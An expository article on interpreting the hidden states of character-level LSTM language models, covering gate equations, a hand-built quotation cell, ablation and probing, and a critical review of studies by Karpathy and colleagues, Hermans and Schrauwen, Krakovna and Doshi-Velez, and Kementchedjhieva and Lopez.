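# Visualising LSTM hidden states: ranking cells, matching patterns and character-level test models

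## What an LSTM computes and what an explanation of it would have to show

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences such as text, speech or daily rainfall. It reads one element at a time and keeps a summary of everything so far in a vector, often of a few hundred numbers. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997, and for some years in the 2010s it was a standard tool for translation, speech recognition and language modelling. Since about 2015, researchers have tried to explain trained LSTMs by colouring each character of a text according to the value of one number in the vector. They might find a number that rises inside quotation marks and conclude that the network keeps track of quotations. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the network does with the number.

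Transformers have replaced LSTMs in most language work, but LSTMs are still used to forecast physical systems. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a global river-flow model built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The model is built around a standard single-layer LSTM, was trained on 18,588 river basins and is designed for real-time forecasting. Researchers also still examine such models. *HydroTuring* (2026) ran physical consistency tests on the released weights of another flood-forecasting LSTM, but could score it on only 11 of 37 tests, mostly because the model outputs no evaporation, storage or heat fluxes to check.

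### The update equations

The simplest recurrent network keeps a single vector, the hidden state $h$, and updates it at every step by

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights that training adjusts, and tanh squashes each coordinate to between −1 and 1. The weights are the same at every step. To train the network, one sends the error at a late step back through all the earlier ones, and each step back multiplies the signal by $U$ and by the slope of tanh. Over many steps the product tends to shrink to almost nothing or to blow up, so the network has trouble learning that something a hundred characters back mattered.

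An LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c$, and changes it mostly by addition. In the notation of Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, with the matrices written out separately and the biases put back in, one layer computes

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
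$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate $g$, the new content, enters the cell state $c$. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old value stays, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the result appears in $h$, which goes to the next step and to the next layer. A cell is one coordinate of $c$ together with its gates (many papers write "neuron" or "unit"). On the direct path from $c_t$ back to $c_{t-1}$, the gradient is multiplied only by $f_t$, so it persists over many steps if $f_t$ stays near 1.

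### Predicting the next character

Much of the work on explaining LSTMs uses character-level language models, which predict the next character of a text from the characters before it. The input $x_t$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of the current character and 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies the top layer's hidden state by an output matrix to get one score per possible character, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Karpathy and colleagues chose this task as a test case because a person can easily check the inputs by eye, for example to see whether a character in a novel is inside a quotation or how far along the line it is.

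Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the character that in fact comes next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right character a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives it 0.01. A model that gave 87 characters equal probability would have a loss of 4.47. Word-level studies often report perplexity, which is $e^L$. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

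### A quotation cell by hand

Karpathy and colleagues call it "a simple exercise" to write down weights for a cell that tracks whether the text is inside a quoted string, and they do not print a solution. One small difficulty is that plain typed text uses the same character for opening and closing quotation marks, so the cell has to respond to the same input in opposite ways depending on its previous value.

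Let $q_t$ be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and give the cell these weights:

$$i_t = \sigma(20q_t - 10), \quad f_t = o_t = \sigma(10), \quad g_t = \tanh(5 - 13h_{t-1}).$$

The input gate is then practically shut except at a quotation mark, and the forget and output gates are practically always open. The candidate is close to +1 when the cell's last output was near 0 and close to −1 when it was near 0.76, which is tanh(1). Run over the word "yes" in quotation marks with a space on either side, starting from zero, the cell goes through these values, rounded to two places:

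| Character | $i_t$ | $f_t$ | $g_t$ | $c_t$ | $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| quotation mark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| y | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| e | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| s | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| quotation mark | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| space | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

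At the opening quotation mark, the input gate opens and the cell adds a candidate value of 1 to its stored 0. Inside the quotation the candidate is −1, but it has no effect because the gate is shut. At the closing mark the gate opens again and the cell adds −1 to its stored 1. Training won't necessarily find such a cell, although Karpathy and colleagues did find cells in real models that track quotations and line length.

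### How long a cell holds a value

If a cell writes nothing new, each step multiplies its value by $f$, and after $n$ steps $f^n$ of it is left. The value halves after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln f}$$

steps. At $f = 0.99$ that is about 69 steps, at $f = 0.9$ it is under 7, and at $f = 0.999$ it is nearly 700. So small differences near 1 matter a great deal. Karpathy and colleagues count a gate as saturated when it is above 0.9, and a forget gate resting just over that line would lose half of the cell's contents within about seven characters.

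Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, derive the same decay as a time constant, $T = -1/\ln f$, the number of steps in which a value shrinks by a factor of $e$ (the halving time is 0.69 of this). Their derivation assumes that the input is zero after the starting point and that the hidden state contributes nothing, so that $f$ depends only on its bias. These assumptions matter even in the toy cell. If the tens in its gates are replaced by fours, $f$ is 0.98 and the input gate at ordinary characters is 0.02. The formula then gives a halving time of 38 steps. But the input gate is not quite shut, so it keeps adding a little of the candidate, which has the wrong sign. After only twenty ordinary characters, a stored 1 has fallen to about 0.43 and a stored 0 has risen to about 0.30, which leaves little difference between inside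 and outside.

For a network running on real text, Mahto and colleagues put the average forget gate over a set of test sequences into the formula. That is reasonable for comparing many cells, but I would not read much into the figure for any single cell. A gate that is 1 for 99 characters and 0 for the hundredth averages 0.99, which suggests gradual decay, even though the cell keeps all its contents for 99 characters and loses them at the hundredth.

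The gate settings affect performance. Mahto and colleagues fixed the gate biases in the lower two layers of a three-layer word-level model before training. Most time constants in the second layer were below 20 words, and the rest ranged up to the thousands. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank test text fell from 61.40 to 59.69, with the largest improvements on rare words.

### Why single cells, and which changes leave the network the same

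A single coordinate in a neural network does not necessarily mean anything. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of two consecutive linear layers, $W_2 W_1 x$. If we rotate the vector between them and build the reverse rotation into $W_2$, every output stays the same, but each coordinate of that vector becomes a different mixture of the old ones. Any meaning that coordinate 5 seemed to have therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

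The gates of an LSTM prevent this change of axes, because they act on each coordinate separately. Suppose two cells have forget gates 1 and 0, so that one step turns $(c_1, c_2)$ into $(c_1, 0)$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become, up to scale, $s = c_1 + c_2$ and $d = c_2 - c_1$. After the step, the new $s$ is $c_1 = (s - d)/2$, where $s$ and $d$ on the right are the values before the step. This depends on $d$ as well as $s$, so a gate that only multiplies $s$ by a number cannot produce it. The rotation would preserve the form of the update only if the two forget gates were always equal.

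Tanh also acts on one coordinate at a time. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) links this to a tendency of activations to cluster along the axes, which may be why single neurons often correspond to single concepts. Single cells are therefore a sensible place to look, but the output layer takes a weighted sum over all of $h$, so a network can also spread a property over many cells (a distributed representation) and recover it from the sum.

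Reordering an LSTM's cells or flipping a cell's sign can leave the network's outputs unchanged. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) lists what must be reordered together: the rows of all four input matrices and all four recurrent matrices, the biases, the columns of the recurrent matrices, and the columns of any matrices that take in $h$ in the next layer. To flip a cell's sign, the weights and bias that feed its candidate are negated. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), this changes the sign of the cell's $g$, $c$ and $h$. Every weight that takes in that cell's $h$ is then negated too, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before. In the toy cell, the candidate becomes $\tanh(-5 - 13h_{t-1})$, where the coefficient of $h_{t-1}$ keeps its sign because it is negated twice. The flipped cell has the value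 −1 inside quotations and serves the same function.

In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag prove that, except in special cases, the input–output behaviour of a simple recurrent network without gates, using an activation function such as tanh, determines its weights up to reordering the cells and flipping their signs. A network with $n$ cells therefore has $2^n n!$ equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion for ten cells. One can check directly that both changes also preserve an LSTM's behaviour, but the proof does not extend to LSTMs, so it does not rule out other changes that do the same.

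A search for "the same" cell in two separately trained networks has to cover all cells, because cell 40 in one has no particular relation to cell 40 in the other. It also has to ignore sign, usually by taking the absolute value of the correlation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) arrives at the same rule for tanh networks. The best of 500 candidates will look fairly good by chance, so a match has to beat a baseline. The two networks may also distribute the computation across their cells differently, in which case no reordering will line them up.

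### Ablation and clamping

An experimenter has to intervene on a cell to find out whether the network uses it. In ablation, the experimenter removes the cell from the trained network, usually by setting it to zero at every step, and measures how much the loss rises. In clamping, the experimenter holds the cell at a chosen value while the network runs and observes how the output changes. For instance, an experimenter could clamp a quotation cell to its "inside" value in the middle of ordinary narration and check whether the probability of a quotation mark rises.

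Zero is not always a neutral value. For the toy cell it means "outside a quotation", so ablation raises the loss only inside quotations, and the average loss over a novel with little dialogue might hardly change. If a cell normally stays near 1, the rest of the network was never trained with that cell at zero, and some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

What an ablation shows also depends on whether the rest of the network stays unchanged. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, distinguishes ablating with the original output weights, which tests whether the trained network still behaves the same, from refitting those weights after the ablation, which tests whether the information is still somewhere in the state. Dräger worked with small tanh networks, not LSTMs, and removed blocks of recurrent connections rather than cells. In one network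 that had learned to replay a stored sequence, deleting one block left accuracy at 1.00, and deleting another reduced it to 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. The harmless deletion is hard to interpret because, as Dräger points out, it may have missed the few directions that such an easy task uses.

### Four claims that one picture can suggest

Suppose a cell lights up inside quotations and goes dark elsewhere. A picture of it may be taken to support any of these claims:

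- Correlation: the cell's value tends to differ between quoted and unquoted text.
- Decoding: from the cell's value alone one can tell, on fresh text, whether a character is inside a quotation.
- Dependence: the network's predictions change when someone changes the cell.
- Mechanism: we know which inputs and weights set the cell, and how the later computation uses it.

Decoding requires more than correlation. Over a million characters, a tiny difference in averages can be statistically certain and still be useless for classifying any one character. The usual test of decoding is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an accurate probe does not establish dependence, because it may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, or because later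 layers may never use the information. The toy cell illustrates the second problem if we zero every weight leading from it to the output but keep its connection to itself. The coloured text looks exactly as before and a probe scores just as well, but deleting the cell now changes no prediction.

A vector can also affect a network's answer when a probe finds little information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, a kind of image network, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from vectors that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding vectors flipped the answer, although probes found little about the count in them. An ablation is therefore still worth running after a probe fails.

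If ablating a cell raises the loss, this supports the claim that the network depends on that cell, for the inputs tested and that way of removing it. Writing about large language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a result does not yet identify the mechanism, since other parts of the network may matter just as much and other explanations may also fit it. More generally, they argue that evidence is compatible with a set of explanations, and that only a new kind of test can narrow that set.

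Two such explanations fit the toy cell. It could be tracking whether the text is inside a quotation or whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd. When marks always come in pairs, both explanations pick out the same stretches of text, so colouring the text cannot distinguish them. The weights show that the cell computes the second. English novels often open every paragraph of a long speech with a quotation mark but close only the last, so a two-paragraph speech contains three marks. The toy cell would switch off at the start of the second paragraph and back on when the speech ends. It would then be off inside quotations and on between them until the next unpaired mark.

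## Character-level models of War and Peace and the Linux kernel

A person can write down the weights of a quotation cell in a few lines, but we need experiments to find out whether a network learns such a cell when it is trained only to predict the next character in running text. Karpathy and colleagues gave the best-known answer in 2015. They name a forerunner from 2013 that had looked for the same kind of memory in networks without gates.

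### A parenthesis held open for 296 characters

In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hermans and Schrauwen stacked five plain tanh layers so that each layer took the hidden state of the one below as input. They trained two such stacks on Wikipedia text, one with output weights on every layer and one with them on the top layer only, and compared them with a single-layer network. All three networks had about 4.9 million parameters.

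To test how long each layer retains information, researchers ran a network on two copies of the same text, one with a wrong character after the first 100 characters. They measured the distance between the two hidden states as the text continued, and averaged the results over 50,000 passages. In both stacks, the effect of the typo faded quickly in the lower layers and slowly in the upper ones. The layers of an untrained stack differed far less, so training produced most of the difference.

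Hermans and Schrauwen then followed the network's score for a closing parenthesis. In one test passage the parenthesis stayed open for 296 characters, longer than the 250-character training sequences. The top layer's contribution to the score stayed high until the parenthesis closed, then dropped immediately. They concluded that the network had learned a nearly stable state that lasts until something ends it, rather than memorising parentheses of various lengths.

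The network did not track every parenthesis. When one pair of parentheses contained several sentences, the probability of a closing mark fell sharply at the first full stop, though not at the stops in abbreviations such as "e.g.". The network also ignored parentheses that opened a sentence and failed on nested ones. The state is therefore better labelled "inside a parenthesis that should close before the sentence does" than "inside a parenthesis", although the 296-character example fits both labels.

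Hermans and Schrauwen also tested whether the networks closed parentheses when generating text. They supplied 100 characters ending in an opening parenthesis and let the network continue. A run failed if the network produced no closing parenthesis within 500 characters or produced a second opening one first. Across 2,000 starts, the single-layer network failed in 28% of cases, the stack with output from the top layer in 16%, and the stack with output from every layer in 12%.

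In the last of these networks, Hermans and Schrauwen could also remove one layer's direct contribution to the output. Without the bottom layer's contribution, the network soon produced long strings of rare symbols. Without the top layer's contribution, it produced word-length strings of letters with plausible syllables. This is evidence that the output depends on whole layers, but they warn against inferring each layer's function from these results. One layer may supply a strong positive bias that another cancels, and removing either would then severely disrupt the output.

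### Two texts and three kinds of network

Karpathy and colleagues moved from layers to single cells, and from plain networks to LSTMs. They chose one text with little explicit structure and one with a lot. The first, *War and Peace*, is 3,258,246 characters of English with almost no markup, and it uses 87 different symbols. For the second, they shuffled the source files of the Linux kernel and joined them into one file of 6,206,996 characters, with 101 different symbols. Source code has brackets that must match, comments, quoted strings and indentation, so a person can state many of its rules exactly. They used about 300,000 characters of each text as the test set.

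On each text they trained LSTMs, plain tanh networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU is a simpler gated design without a separate cell state. Its update gate $z$ mixes the old hidden state with a candidate:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

Each kind of network had one, two or three layers and up to four sizes: roughly 50,000, 130,000, 400,000 and 1.3 million parameters. A one-layer LSTM reaches these sizes with 64, 128, 256 and 512 cells. Deeper networks have fewer cells per layer so that their parameter counts match; a three-layer LSTM of the largest size works out at about 240 cells per layer.

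Training used a common shortcut called truncated backpropagation, in which the error signal travelled back through at most 100 characters. As a result, no weight changed directly because of a link between two characters further apart than that.

The table shows the lowest test loss that each kind of network reached at any depth, and the test loss of a model that only counts character sequences.

| Model | *War and Peace*, smallest size | *War and Peace*, best | Linux, smallest size | Linux, best |
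|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.442 | 1.082 | 1.331 | 0.840 |
| GRU | 1.373 | 1.077 | 1.298 | 0.829 |
| Plain tanh | 1.396 | 1.239 | 1.371 | 1.116 |
| 20-gram | – | 1.195 | – | 0.889 |

The plain networks have no results in the largest size class, so their best results come from models with 400,000 parameters. The gated networks still did better at equal size. With 400,000 parameters on *War and Peace*, the best LSTM had a loss of 1.137 and the best GRU 1.138. But at the smallest size, the plain network did better than the LSTM on the novel. Adding a second layer usually helped, while adding a third made no consistent difference.

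### The cells that colour picked out

Karpathy and colleagues printed passages from each text and coloured every character by the value of tanh(c) in one cell of their best LSTM for that text, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell in the *War and Peace* network starts each line at a high value and falls a little with every character until the next line break. Another turns on inside quotations. In the kernel network, they found cells that turn on inside the parentheses after an "if", or inside strings and comments, and one whose value grows with the depth of indentation.

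Finding a quotation cell answered a real doubt, because gradient descent with a truncated error signal might never have produced one. Karpathy and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated such cells on real text before.

One of the printed quotations runs for about 230 characters, more than twice the reach of the error signal, and the quotation cell stays on for all of it. The paper's hypothesis is that the cell first develops on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalises to longer ones. This is plausible but not automatic, because a forget gate of 0.993 keeps half of a stored value over 100 characters and only a fifth over 230. To keep half over 230 characters, either the gate has to stay at about 0.997 or the cell has to refresh its value as the quotation goes on. Refreshing is closer to the stable state that Hermans and Schrauwen had in mind. The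 paper reports gates only in aggregate, but printing this cell's gates over the passage would have settled which mechanism it used.

The colour also shows tanh(c), whereas the rest of the network receives h. If the output gate is near 0, a cell can show a clear pattern in the colours but have almost no effect on the rest of the network at that moment.

### What saturated gates can tell us

Karpathy and colleagues gathered bulk statistics by running the networks on test text and counting how often each gate was above 0.9 (right-saturated) or below 0.1 (left-saturated). They plotted each gate as a dot, with the fraction of time it was right-saturated on one axis and the fraction it was left-saturated on the other.

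Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and Karpathy and colleagues describe these cells as "nearly perfect integrators". No forget gate was below 0.1 almost all the time, so no cell discarded its past at every step. No output gate was permanently open or shut, so the gap between tanh(c) and h matters in practice.

Calling a cell an integrator goes further than the count supports. Forget gates of 0.91 and 0.999 both count as saturated and land at the same point on the plot, but over a 70-character line the first keeps roughly a thousandth of the cell's initial value and the second keeps 93%. Showing long memory would require the actual forget gate values, on a scale that spreads out the region near 1. It would also require the input gate values, since a cell that keeps everything but also writes at every step soon holds a mixture.

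The first layer's gates, unlike those of the other two, were seldom near either extreme. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in all their models but say they struggle to explain it. In the GRU, the first layer's update gates were rarely below 0.1, and its reset gates, which control how much of the old state enters the candidate, were almost never above 0.9. The researchers take this to mean that the layer barely uses its previous state. But these cut-offs are also coarse. An update gate at 0.2 is above the 0.1 cut-off but keeps 80% of the old state at each step, so the layer would still have a short memory, with a half-life of about three characters.

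### Against a model that sees 20 characters

Besides examining the inside of the network with pictures and gate counts, Karpathy and colleagues asked whether its predictions depend on text from much earlier. They compared it with n-gram models, which estimate the next character by counting what followed the last n characters (up to 20) in the training text, and fall back on shorter contexts when a long one is rare. They also trained feed-forward networks on the last n characters, but these began to overfit when n exceeded a few characters.

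The paper's text compares recurrent networks with the 20-gram model, giving losses of 1.077 against 1.195 on *War and Peace* and 0.84 against 0.889 on the kernel. The 1.077 belongs to a three-layer GRU, but the 0.84 belongs to an LSTM, although a GRU did better on the kernel. The slip hardly affects the comparison, but the paper displays the cells of LSTMs, and the best LSTM reached 1.082 on *War and Peace*. At that loss, the LSTM gave the correct character about 12% more probability than the 20-gram model did, in the geometric mean. The LSTM's file takes up at most 11 megabytes, while the 20-gram model takes up 3 gigabytes.

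A lower loss than a 20-gram model does not prove that the LSTM uses anything older than 20 characters. On *War and Peace*, the n-gram loss stopped falling at n = 7, where it was 1.194. Characters 8 to 20 surely contain information about what comes next, but the n-gram model failed to use it, so an LSTM could reach a lower loss just by making better use of the same 20 characters. Karpathy and colleagues call the lower loss weak evidence, partly because the smoothing method they used was designed for words.

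Breaking the result down by character gives better evidence. In the novel, the LSTM's largest advantage was on the line break, which comes about every 70 characters. Predicting it requires knowing roughly how long the current line is, which cannot be worked out from 20 characters of context. In the kernel, the largest advantages were on spaces, brackets and other characters that give code its structure. The 20-gram model did better mainly on capital letters and digits, where long memory has no obvious benefit.

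### Closing braces, and the order of learning

In C code, a closing brace may come hundreds of characters after the matching opening brace. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the test text by that distance and averaged the probability that each model assigned to them. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM's average was only slightly higher than the 20-gram model's. Beyond that, the opening brace was outside the 20-gram model's context and its average stayed roughly flat, while the LSTM's advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters.

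In the 2015 version of the paper, the advantage then slowly declines as the dependence becomes harder to track. But in the shorter version for a 2016 workshop, Karpathy and colleagues describe it as roughly constant after 60 characters and suggest that the LSTM may have trouble with longer distances. A constant advantage could equally mean that the LSTM has no such trouble, since it would be as far ahead at 300 characters as at 60.

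Either way, the test does not show that the network matches braces, because it could be predicting closing braces from indentation. Kernel programmers usually put a closing brace on its own line, indented one level less than the line before. A network that remembers the current indentation can predict that a brace is likely when the new line starts further left, without remembering the opening brace. The 20-gram model often lacks this clue because the start of the previous line is too far back. Karpathy and colleagues had already found a cell that tracks indentation. Running the same network on code with the indentation removed would help to separate the two explanations.

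They also followed the LSTM through its first three passes over the training text and compared its predictions with those of the feed-forward networks that see one, two, three or four characters. As a measure they used the symmetric KL divergence between two predicted distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$D(p,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

which is zero when the predictions agree. The LSTM was first closest to the one-character network, then to the two-character network, and so on up to four. So it learned short dependencies before slightly longer ones. The comparison stops at four characters, and it says nothing about when a line-length cell or a quotation cell forms.

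### Sorting the errors

Karpathy and colleagues counted a character as an error when the model gave it a probability below 0.5. The best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on the 330,000 test characters of *War and Peace*, or 42%. The researchers sorted these errors with a series of "oracles", rules that each remove every remaining error of a certain type, as if some improvement had fixed it.

| Oracle, in order of use | Errors it removes | Share of all errors |
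|---|---|---|
| n-gram | Characters that at least one model of the last 1 to 9 characters gets right | 18% |
| Memory | Characters after the first in words that already appeared in the recent text | 6% |
| Rare words | Characters in words that occur at most 5 times in the training text | 9% |
| Word starts | Characters straight after a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Punctuation and the rest | Punctuation, then whatever is left | 30% (by subtraction) |

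The memory category comes from a recurring failure. In "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", if the LSTM fails to predict the letters of the first "Mary", it nearly always fails on the second with almost the same pattern of errors. A model with a usable record of recent text would do better the second time. The quotation cell and the line-length cell each store a single value, which suggests that the network had not learned to store and look up a string of letters.

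The largest category is harder to interpret. Several first letters are usually reasonable when a new word begins, so even an ideal reader of Tolstoy would often give the right one a probability below 0.5. Some of that 37% is uncertainty in the text that no network could remove.

Karpathy and colleagues applied the same oracles to a two-layer LSTM from the smallest class, which had a twenty-sixth as many parameters as the large model. It made 184,000 errors, 44,000 more than the large model. Of the extra errors, 36,000 were n-gram errors, 5,000 were among those left after all the oracles had been applied, and 3,000 were in the other categories. Going by the percentages above, n-gram errors fell from about 61,000 in the small model to 25,000 in the large one, while all other errors fell only from about 123,000 to 115,000. They inferred that it "might be necessary to develop new architectural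 improvements" and that making the basic model bigger might not be enough.

Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the oracles affects this result. An error that both the n-gram oracle and the rare-word oracle could remove counts as an n-gram error because that oracle comes first. If the larger network improves on a rare word, some of that gain will appear under n-grams. The threshold also hides progress, since a character whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.45 counts as an error both times. Both networks learned from the same 2.6 million characters, so the comparison tests the effect of more parameters but not of more text, which Karpathy and colleagues expected to help with rare words.

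Later developments support their guess about architecture but don't test the claim about scale. They suggested handling repeated names with a network that attends to its recent history. Transformers, which succeeded LSTMs in language work, do this. But transformers also became far larger than any of these networks and trained on vastly more text, so the effects of design and scale on their success can't be neatly separated. For LSTMs, the direct test would repeat the error breakdown at many network sizes and with growing amounts of text. Two networks and one novel are too few to establish that scale improves only short-range prediction.

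### The problem of choosing cells by eye

The line-length cell has the strongest evidence of any cell in the paper. The novel breaks its lines about every 70 characters, the LSTM predicts those breaks much better than a 20-gram model, and one cell's value declines steadily over each line. Karpathy and colleagues write that the cell "seems particularly well-tuned for this specific task", but they do not remove or clamp it. The network might predict line breaks from this cell, from another that carries the same count, or from a sum over dozens of cells that each look like noise. The plot of this cell and the model's loss would be the same in all three cases. To test whether the network uses this cell, an experimenter could clamp it to its end-of-line value when a line is only 20 characters long and check whether the probability of a line break jumps at the next space.

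The other difficulty is that viewers pick cells from a large pool. By the estimate above, the large three-layer LSTM has roughly 730 cells, and a viewer can try many labels on each, such as quotations, brackets, names, line position and dialogue. If each cell had a 1% chance of accidentally resembling something on a short passage, the viewer would find about seven that did. A cell that stays on for 230 characters and switches off at the closing mark is unlikely to be one of these accidents, but for weaker patterns the picture alone can't settle the question. The remedy is to write down the label after looking at one part of the text, then measure how often the cell agrees with it on another part, including places where the cell should be off. Karpathy and colleagues report no such score for any cell.

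The share of readable cells is also unclear. In 2015 Karpathy informally estimated it at about 5% and said that a large portion of the others did nothing he could interpret. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, credited Karpathy and colleagues with a figure of around 10%, but that figure appears in neither version of Karpathy and colleagues' paper. Without a rule for what counts as readable, these percentages depend on who inspects the cells and how long they spend doing it.

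### Decision trees in place of the eye

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez wanted a more systematic way to find readable dimensions of the hidden state, so they fitted a decision tree to one dimension at a time. The tree predicts that dimension's value from a series of yes-or-no tests on the preceding characters. This replaces an impression such as "this cell seems to follow comments" with an explicit rule that others can check.

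Krakovna and Doshi-Velez applied this to a hybrid model rather than an ordinary LSTM. They first trained a hidden Markov model (HMM) on the text. An HMM is always in one of a fixed number of states, moves between them with fixed probabilities, and produces each character with a probability that depends on the current state. They then combined the HMM's state probabilities with a small LSTM at the output layer, so the LSTM only had to fill the gaps in the HMM's predictions. They hoped this would let them use an LSTM small enough to interpret one dimension at a time.

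The hybrid that Krakovna and Doshi-Velez examined had 10 HMM states and 10 LSTM dimensions. On Linux code, the trees showed that the LSTM dimensions mostly followed comment characters. In the later version of the paper, the researchers take this as a sign that comments have a distributed representation. "Redundant" may be the better word, because several dimensions each reveal comments, whereas no single cell would do so in a strictly distributed representation. The difference matters for ablation. If many cells carry the same information, removing one may change little, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network does not use that information.

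Neither version reports how well the tree predicts its dimension on new text, so the tree does not yet supply the missing score. A tree that uses only the most recent characters would also have trouble describing a cell whose value depends on a quotation mark 230 characters back. The networks are also weak. The hybrid with 10 states and 10 dimensions had a loss of 2.14 on its Linux text, while the best LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues reached 0.84 on theirs, and their model that used only the last two characters reached 1.95. Findings about such a small network may not apply to one that tracks quotations and line lengths.

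One other experiment in the first version tests how much information a simple summary of an LSTM loses. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained a two-layer LSTM, recorded its hidden states and fitted a 20-state HMM to them. The HMM's states were readable, but they lost much of the information that made the LSTM a good predictor. On Shakespeare, this HMM had a loss of 2.74, compared with 2.50 for a 20-state HMM trained directly on the characters and 2.41 for an LSTM with only five dimensions.

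### A word cell in a model of Wikipedia

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, started from the same kind of picture and tested it further. Their model was a single-layer LSTM with 256 cells, trained on 7 million characters of English Wikipedia. The model generated the invented word in the title, which combines "indicate" and "-ment".

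They chose cells by running the training text through the network and recording the five places where each cell had its largest absolute value. About 40 cells, or 16%, had a pattern they could recognise by eye. One peaked at closing punctuation, and another after strings such as "introdu" and "concentra", where an ending like "-ction" or "-tion" is likely to follow. Five peaks are a narrow basis for labelling a cell because they leave out its behaviour at moderate values.

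The cell that most interested Kementchedjhieva and Lopez peaks at the ends of words and of shorter words inside longer ones, such as "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly". They considered that it might mark the end of a familiar string or predict that a space comes next. If it predicted spaces, its value should rise and fall with the probability that the model gives to a space, but the correlation over the whole training text was only 0.08. The cell also did not peak at a closing bracket, after which a space is very likely. They did not ablate the cell, but these results rule out a simple space predictor. However, correlation measures only linear relations, and the network could still combine this cell with others to predict spaces.

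They next tested whether the network's state contains the boundaries of morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, as in "drink+ing". They froze the trained LSTM and trained a second LSTM on top of it to mark the boundaries, using 2,275 words with known divisions. The second LSTM reached an F1 of 53.3, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked boundaries that are right) and recall (the share of true boundaries that are marked). An earlier system reached 86.5, but it also had access to later letters.

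| Kind of boundary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word, where a word could also end ("agree+ment") | 76.6 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Inside a word, where no word could end ("dis+like") | 23.1 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
| The actual end of a word | 98.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The breakdown fits the behaviour of the word cell. The network seems to learn where words end and to find morphemes mostly where they look like words. Context also matters. After "the Himalayan regions of", where the preposition "in" would be ungrammatical, the probe put no boundary after the "in" of "intensely". After "the English term propaganda", where "in" could follow, it marked one after the "in" of "included".

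It is less certain how much of this comes from the language model, because the probe is itself an LSTM with its own memory and could have learned to find some boundaries on its own. Training the same probe on a network with random weights would have shown how many, but Kementchedjhieva and Lopez report no such comparison. The same reservation applies to a second probe, which identified the part of speech of 87% of words correctly.

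Their last test avoids much of this problem because it measures the language model's own predictions. Some English suffixes attach to only one class of word. For example, "-ment" attaches to verbs and "-hood" to nouns. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez let the model invent words, kept plausible ones such as "restruct" and "cosmony", and used the part-of-speech probe to sort them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. They then computed the probability of each suffix after each invented word as a product over its letters, for instance

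$$p(\text{ion} \mid \text{edit}) = p(\text{i} \mid \text{edit}) \cdot p(\text{o} \mid \text{editi}) \cdot p(\text{n} \mid \text{editio}).$$

Invented words matter here because the model cannot have memorised which suffix follows them.

Of the 19 suffixes tested, 11 were most probable after the right class of word. The suffix "-ment" was more than twice as probable after verbs as after nouns or adjectives. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez describe the overall result as almost 70%, but 11 out of 19 is 58%. If the class for each suffix were chosen at random from the three, 11 or more would be right about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes the suffixes are independent, but pairs like "-able" and "-ably" are not, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 2% suggests.

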